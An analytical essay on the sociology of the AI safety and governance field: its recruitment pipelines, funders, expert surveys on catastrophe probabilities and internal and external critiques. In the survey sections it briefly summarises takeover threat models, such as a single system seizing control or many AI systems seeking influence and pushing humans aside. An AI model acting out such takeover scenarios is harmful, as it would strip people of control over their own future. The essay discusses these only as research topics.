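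The team first looked at whom the Future Fund supported, then analysed four sites where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists these as career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The study's main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a student might take career advice based on forecasts of AI progress and later write forecasts or research that advisers use to persuade other students.

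Ahmed discussed career advice in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. 80,000 Hours sorts its job board by the problems effective altruists care about. It presented AI safety as a neglected problem, but Ahmed thinks that label no longer fits because so much money has gone into the field. She also found that people came from a narrow range of subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics, and that they read the same books, including *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. They published much of their research on web forums without peer review, and others there quickly built on it. People's errors would be correlated under these conditions.

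Some of what Ahmed heard suggests that beliefs varied more. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest, but not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She had also met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community and did not agree with all its ideas. Membership is therefore a poor guide to what someone believes. But people who join for the community may later pick up its beliefs.

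Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the journal issue that published the study, went further. He told Hendrix that there was a well-funded effort to create "a funnel" that pulls scientists and policy specialists into "a very specific ideology". The four sites are good evidence of what the community offers newcomers, but they are not enough to support his claim. To show that the community changed newcomers' beliefs, the researchers would have had to ask the same people before and after.

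The choice of starting point also limits the study. Researchers who begin with one donor's grants will tend to find people who are connected to one another through that donor. The team also chose not to examine the rival AI ethics community in depth, so readers cannot tell whether AI safety is unusually close-knit for a young field.

The journal issue had a selection problem too. Its editors gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and the authors then reviewed one another's work. The editors thought, perhaps correctly, that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the field. But authors who share a view of the AI industry are likely to miss the same mistakes, as effective altruists may when they review each other.

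Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, reach a similar description by tracing the history of the field's ideas and donors. They report other scholars' criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute the uniformity partly to the rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. They also credit that community with high standards of argument and an openness to inconvenient truths. Those habits should reduce some shared errors, though people can argue carefully and still overlook an assumption they all make.

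### Replies to the criticism

Defenders can point out that every field selects for people who believe its subject is important. Few people become oncologists if they think cancer research is pointless, and nobody discounts oncologists' views on tumours for that reason. Biologists have also put far more work into the case for evolution than creationists have into theirs, mainly because the evidence supports evolution.

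Oncologists, however, regularly learn that they were wrong when treatments fail in trials. Campos and Schiff note that some of the harms this field worries about may only appear in the future, which leaves it with little feedback on what works. Outside checks could partly make up for this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten technical papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Navaie coded this small pilot sample alone, and governance research may differ.

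The four beliefs also differ in how testable they are. AI has advanced very quickly since 2016, so people who joined the field early because they expected rapid progress were right about that, regardless of how they were selected. Events have not settled whether AI threatens human survival, and no experiment could show how much moral weight the far future deserves.

Organisations may also have a practical reason to care what recruits believe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the case for having funded a safety organisation becomes much weaker when people leave it for work that undermines its purpose, so organisations should hire more carefully. A funder that wants to reduce catastrophic risk can reasonably prefer people who share that aim, but their agreement about the risk is then not independent evidence that the funder was right.

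A better defence of the programmes is that selecting people for understanding can raise agreement without any bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants understand the arguments about AI risk well, and 60% of them accept those arguments. Only 5% of the other 800 do, so 160 applicants, or 16%, accept the arguments overall. If a programme admitted only the 200 who understood the arguments, 60% of its members would accept them, a larger rise than the biased filter produced in three stages. These numbers are also invented, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to work on AI safety.

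This defence holds only if a well-informed critic is as likely to get in as a well-informed believer. The Centre for Effective Altruism turns down would-be organisers who agree with the ideas without understanding them, but the defence also requires it to accept people who understand the ideas and reject them. Selectors who find the arguments convincing may be tempted to treat disagreement as a sign that an applicant has not understood. A programme could guard against this by asking applicants to set out the best case on both sides, and having people from outside the movement mark the answers without knowing which side the applicant favours.

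## Whether recruits thought alike and whether research narrowed

In surveys from 2020 and 2021, researchers on long-term AI risk disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is. If recruitment had filtered strongly for shared beliefs, their views should have been closer. They were more alike in what they chose to study.

### How likely a catastrophe seemed

In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and similar organisations to estimate two probabilities. The first was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was that it would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied (38%) gave median answers of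 20% and 30%. One answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

The researcher had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave a figure above 10% on the closest survey question. These were ten of the 15 who did technical research and one of the four who worked solely on strategy. Four people are too few to show that governance researchers were less worried. Unless opinions had shifted since 2017, the researcher, a well-connected insider, had overestimated how much colleagues agreed.

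Social pressure may have pushed the answers up or down. The researcher, who thought the risk was high, warned that some respondents might have leaned towards that view. A participant in a similar survey remembered the opposite worry, that honest estimates would make the community look weird.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, surveyed a larger group. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) answered. Many worked at organizations that effective altruists had founded or funded, but the list also included Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal. The median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10%. The mean was 23%, because some people gave much higher figures.

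Respondents may have had different events in mind. The survey's definition of a catastrophe included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently short of its potential. A reader commenting on the original survey post pointed out that this would technically cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI could have prevented. The survey team had meant to include such cases but agreed that the instructions should have said so clearly.

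AI researchers in general gave lower estimates, but half of those who answered AI Impacts' third survey still put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, according to Scientific American. That figure may be too high. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited, but he declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

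A similar gap had appeared years earlier. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Most of the recruitment programmes did not yet exist, so they cannot be the only cause, and self-selection is another likely one.

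### Different routes to disaster

Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know how researchers thought a catastrophe would happen. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused one, then to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

In the scenario named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Two more scenarios came from the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually push humans aside. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The last two scenarios were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI.

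The median estimates for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%. Individual answers were much less even. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

The average distance from the mean is a rough measure of how much respondents disagreed. If they had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, one-sixth of them would have been 83 percentage points above the mean for any given scenario and the rest 17 points below it, for an average distance of about 28 points. The actual averages ranged from 9 to 18 points, about a third to two-thirds of that extreme.

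Respondents were not very sure of their answers either. On a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), their median confidence was 2. This is evidence against the idea that recruits had simply absorbed a doctrine. Differences in what people fear also matter for governance, because someone who mainly fears war will want different agreements from someone who mainly fears that companies will lose control of their systems.

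The respondents still had much in common. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals a combined probability of 50%. Everyone in the sample had chosen to work on AI safety or governance. Because the stakes are so high, a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 98% can both think the work is worth a career. The surveys are good evidence that estimates varied, but they cannot show whether recruitment had kept out people who thought the subject was a distraction.

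### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, then at FHI and now director of GovAI, questioned the standard arguments in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He gave it at an effective altruism conference in London, to the people most likely to accept those arguments.

Garfinkel accepted that AI would probably transform the world, but he did not accept that working on it was therefore a good way to influence the distant future. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could probably have done little that would still make a foreseeable difference today. In his view, the important thing is leverage, meaning a chance to influence an outcome that could go either way and will then last.

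He then considered three more specific reasons for concern. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but few people had studied whether it would, and even a fairly large war might not change the course of the next thousand years. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past decisions were permanent and had results that anyone could have predicted.

The third was that an advanced system might cause a disastrous accident. Garfinkel noted that the published case for this rested mostly on *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, both largely written before the rise of modern machine learning. In the usual story, a system first becomes enormously capable, then receives a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and pursues it ruthlessly. Machine-learning developers instead use feedback to direct a system's behaviour while it becomes more capable. They had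 also trained systems to do things nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so Garfinkel saw no clear reason why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

Garfinkel also gave social reasons why effective altruists might care too much about AI. The topic was fun to talk about and had become part of the community's culture. Sceptical AI researchers rarely took the time to read and answer all the arguments, and non-experts feared sounding ignorant. He told his audience to watch for "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing.

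In the scenario survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field, yet they still worked on AI. This could be motivated reasoning, but people also change their reasons for studying a subject as they learn more about it. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first, without finding the old scenario less plausible. A better test would be whether people lowered their estimate of the total risk when an argument they had relied on became weaker, but the published results do not cover this.

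80,000 Hours later released a long interview with Garfinkel. In its summary, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the classic arguments had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes, and reported his view that they had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment. One listener put the chance of a sudden leap in AI capabilities this century at about 50% after reading *Superintelligence*, 10–30% before hearing the interview, and 5–20% after it. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), Garfinkel also warned people against deferring to Yudkowsky, who thought misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He listed earlier forecasts that had failed, including one that Yudkowsky's own team could build human-level AI before 2010.

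Garfinkel still became director of the field's best-known research centre, which is strong evidence that its leaders tolerated doubts about the standard arguments. But he never doubted that the work was worth doing. In 2018 he put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above" most other areas, because they offered plausible ways to help and were so neglected. A sceptic who thought the field should shrink would test its leaders' tolerance more.

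### The consensus of 2023

Experts appeared to agree much more about what AI companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 people how far they agreed with 50 statements about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and 51 (55%) replied. All seven authors, including Garfinkel, worked at GovAI. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

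The researchers first selected sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals, and then added some people from elsewhere. They judged expertise by evidence such as publications and job titles, and admitted that the list was probably biased towards people they knew. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AI companies and 13 in academia.

Company employees agreed most, with an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics. This may be partly because their employers already did some of what the statements recommended, such as paying people to attack a model in search of flaws. The statements were also general enough to make agreement easy. Someone can support outside audits without agreeing on who should do them or what should happen when a model fails. The authors suspected that more specific statements would have had less support.

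Academics and company employees differed more on whether companies should notify a government before releasing a powerful model. Academics gave this an average score of 1.5 and company employees 0.5, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

The survey is good evidence that people GovAI regarded as experts supported a basic set of precautions, even when they worked for the companies that would have to follow them. It is weak evidence of agreement outside that group. The paper recommended that later surveys include people from fields such as aviation safety and the social study of technology. A scholar of employment law might have supported all 50 practices and still thought that they did not address the worst problems.

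Later that year Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts and received 19 replies. All 19 respondents were concerned about catastrophic risks. Their answers on what share of effective altruism's people and money should go to AI safety over the next year or two ranged from about 20% to about 100%. Most thought that contact with the movement improved people's safety work. The organisers warned that the respondents were experts well known to the Centre's experienced staff. Among respondents who worked on governance, the most supported statement was that the field should include many more people who were not into effective altruism.

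### Safety and ethics researchers compared

These surveys mostly left out people who study the ethics of AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of researchers. It surveyed 93 and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that attracts both safety and ethics specialists. Of those surveyed, 32 were technical researchers, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked in governance, and 10 worked on moral and philosophical questions.

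Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers about studies with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. Researchers in all four groups thought these studies valuable for finding out how AI harms people, but disagreed about which methods produce sound evidence. Technical researchers tended to value the studies less and collaborated less with other disciplines. The survey concerned methods more than beliefs about risk, so it does not settle whether governance researchers are unusually worried about extinction. It suggests that part of the divide between safety and ethics comes from training, so a computer scientist and a sociologist might agree that an AI system is dangerous but not accept each other's evidence.

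### What the 2018 agenda covered

Topics are easier to compare than beliefs, because researchers publish them. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out the questions that the group at Oxford thought most worth answering. Allan Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up. The page numbers in the table of contents show roughly how much space he gave each subject:

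| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Possible capabilities of AI and other technologies | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting progress | 4 |
| AI safety | 9 |
| Domestic politics, including surveillance, inequality and jobs | 5 |
| International political economy | 2 |
| International security, including arms races | 7 |
| Ideal governance | 4 |

Safety and international security together took up 16 of the 37 pages. Surveillance and the loss of jobs had their own headings, but bias and discrimination did not. Headings are only a rough guide to a text's contents, but they show which problems Dafoe used to organise the field.

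The group's early researchers similarly worked on present-day issues, often with the long term in mind. In a presentation, Dafoe (2019) listed surveys of AI experts and papers by Garfinkel on the strategic properties of AI, and described policy work as translating long-term goals into near-term action. GovAI also studied what the American public thought of AI, and Garfinkel wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had worked on surveillance, privacy and near-term security.

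While Dafoe was mostly asking about machines that nobody had built, scholars elsewhere were publishing on different questions. *What Is AI Safety?* cites work from 2018 by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru and by Safiya Noble on algorithmic bias, and by Paul Nemitz on the concentration of power in private hands. In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang refers to Virginia Eubanks's description of a "digital poorhouse", in which automated systems treat poor people and minorities unfairly. Many of these harms came from systems that companies and public agencies were already using, so researchers could examine the systems and talk to the people affected.

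Both groups were interested in labour and surveillance. On labour, Dafoe cited economists such as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on inequality and unemployment. On surveillance, however, he asked whether it might make dictatorships more durable, while a privacy lawyer might ask what remedy an employee has when an employer reads their messages. Ordinary legal questions like this had little place in an agenda built around extreme risks.

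### Recruitment, money or choice

Dafoe first drafted the agenda in July 2017, before FHI started its scholars programme and before GovAI existed, so the recruitment programmes cannot have produced the original choice of topics. They probably helped preserve it, since BlueDot assigned the agenda to newcomers and fellowships asked applicants about the long-term future.

Dafoe explained in the preface that he thought extreme risks were often more urgent to anticipate and less likely to be solved by the market. He was also writing, he said, for people who put extreme stakes first, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He told researchers to prefer questions that were important, tractable and neglected, the same test effective altruists use to choose causes. Under that test, researchers had a reason to leave bias to the scholars who already studied it.

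His acknowledgements show how closely ideas, recruitment and money were connected. He thanked Bostrom and Toby Ord, who had supplied much of the philosophy; Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn, who had advised newcomers on careers; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which was funding FHI. He also thanked political scientists from outside the movement, such as Duncan Snidal and Kenneth Schultz. The document contains no evidence that a funder dictated the topics, and a funder had no need to, because the funder and the researchers already agreed on what mattered. Separating the effect of funding from that of shared beliefs would require comparing what similar researchers studied when they had different funders.

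A few years later, researchers inside the field were calling for a wider range of topics. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that people who study existential risk should also examine systems already in use. Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted the usual picture of a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. If the accumulative picture is right, preventing a catastrophe requires the research on present harms that the early agenda left mostly to others.

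### Cremer and Kemp's objection

The most detailed critique of the field's values also came from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in moving beyond human biology; total utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism.

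Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would accept this. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes total utilitarianism.

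They acknowledged that an unpopular belief may still be true, but they were concerned that a small group supported by very rich donors was advising governments about risks that everyone would have to bear. For example, Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but in *The Precipice* he recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of measures to delay, stop or democratically control its development. Someone who does not expect technology to bring about a paradise has less reason to accept the risk of developing advanced AI.

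Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the debate about which futures are worth having. They also wanted a more varied field, and public deliberation over the policies it recommends.

Their description fits Bostrom's early papers better than it fits AI governance as a whole. Dafoe included sections on values and institutions in his agenda and asked how to find out and combine what people want. People can also fear dictatorship or nuclear war without being utilitarians. But Dafoe described the danger from misaligned AI as extinction "or other permanent loss in value", which leaves open whose values count. The field has since become more open to slowing AI down. BlueDot's 2023 course included an argument for it, and some of the experts Justen and colleagues surveyed wanted a pause or ban on artificial general intelligence.

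A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that democratic control of funding would make it impossible to find neglected causes or to back projects that are unlikely to succeed but could have very large benefits. This is a serious objection to letting the public choose grants, since AI governance might well have lost such a vote in 2016. It applies much less to Cremer and Kemp's main proposal, which was to consult the public about policies.

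### Gebru and Transformer on a closed community

Gebru, one of the critics in the Washington Post's later investigation, called effective altruism's brand of AI safety dangerous in a 2022 Wired essay. In their review of the field's history, Bo and colleagues report the criticism that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders. They cite Gebru's later work with Émile Torres and the study by Shazeda Ahmed's team.

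The surveys are evidence against the strongest version of this charge, because they found that researchers disagreed about both the size of the danger and its causes. They do not rule out a narrower version, that people had to accept a certain set of questions before anyone would listen to their answers.

Transformer described problems in a field with its own funders, training programmes and websites, where researchers often share friends, homes and partners. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to the study of AI models' inner workings kept rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI models with the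 ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too quick to see it.

These examples concern technical research, and governance may have different problems. A governance researcher who wants to change a law has to persuade officials and lawyers from outside the community, so bad arguments may be challenged sooner. But officials can more easily judge whether a proposal is practical than whether the forecast behind it is sound.

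The article also gave arguments in the field's defence. People who know one another can exchange results within hours, while even the fastest conferences take about three months. Academic peer review in computer science is often poor, and public agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research. Krueger said that until recently most academics had considered the field "very fringe". Outsiders therefore bear some responsibility for the field's isolation, since young researchers had to rely on insiders when nobody else would fund or publish them.

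Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving was its main funder. Coefficient Giving evidently does not prevent all criticism, but the article also shows how hard it is to find a close observer of AI safety whom Coefficient Giving does not fund.

### Can a field be right and still too narrow?

Defenders of the early field can say that its topics were badly neglected. In 2018 Dafoe called the neglect of AI's largest possible effects "striking", and few researchers elsewhere were studying how to prevent an arms race over superhuman AI. This is a good defence of each person's choice of topic, but a weaker defence of giving a whole generation of newcomers the same reading list. They would need to know about discrimination and employment law to notice when those subjects affected their own work.

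Other donors were also free to pay for different research, and a foundation has no duty to fund every subject equally. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for work on risks from AI by December 2021, some of it unrelated to existential risk. They did not show that this money would otherwise have gone to studies of bias.

The argument is weaker once researchers begin to influence law. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could satisfy one and fail the other, so it matters who defines "safe". One document can also address both concerns, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did by covering civil rights and jobs as well as biological weapons.

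The early researchers' best reply is that their concerns have become mainstream. Companies now test models for dangerous capabilities, and governments have held summits on subjects that most academics once dismissed. People who said in 2017 that advanced AI would become an urgent political problem were right, contrary to critics who called the whole subject a distraction.

Even if the researchers were right that the problem was important, their answers to a 2020 survey suggest that they looked for its causes in too few places. The median respondent considered the *Superintelligence* scenario no more likely than war or misuse, yet it had received far more scrutiny than any of the others. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.
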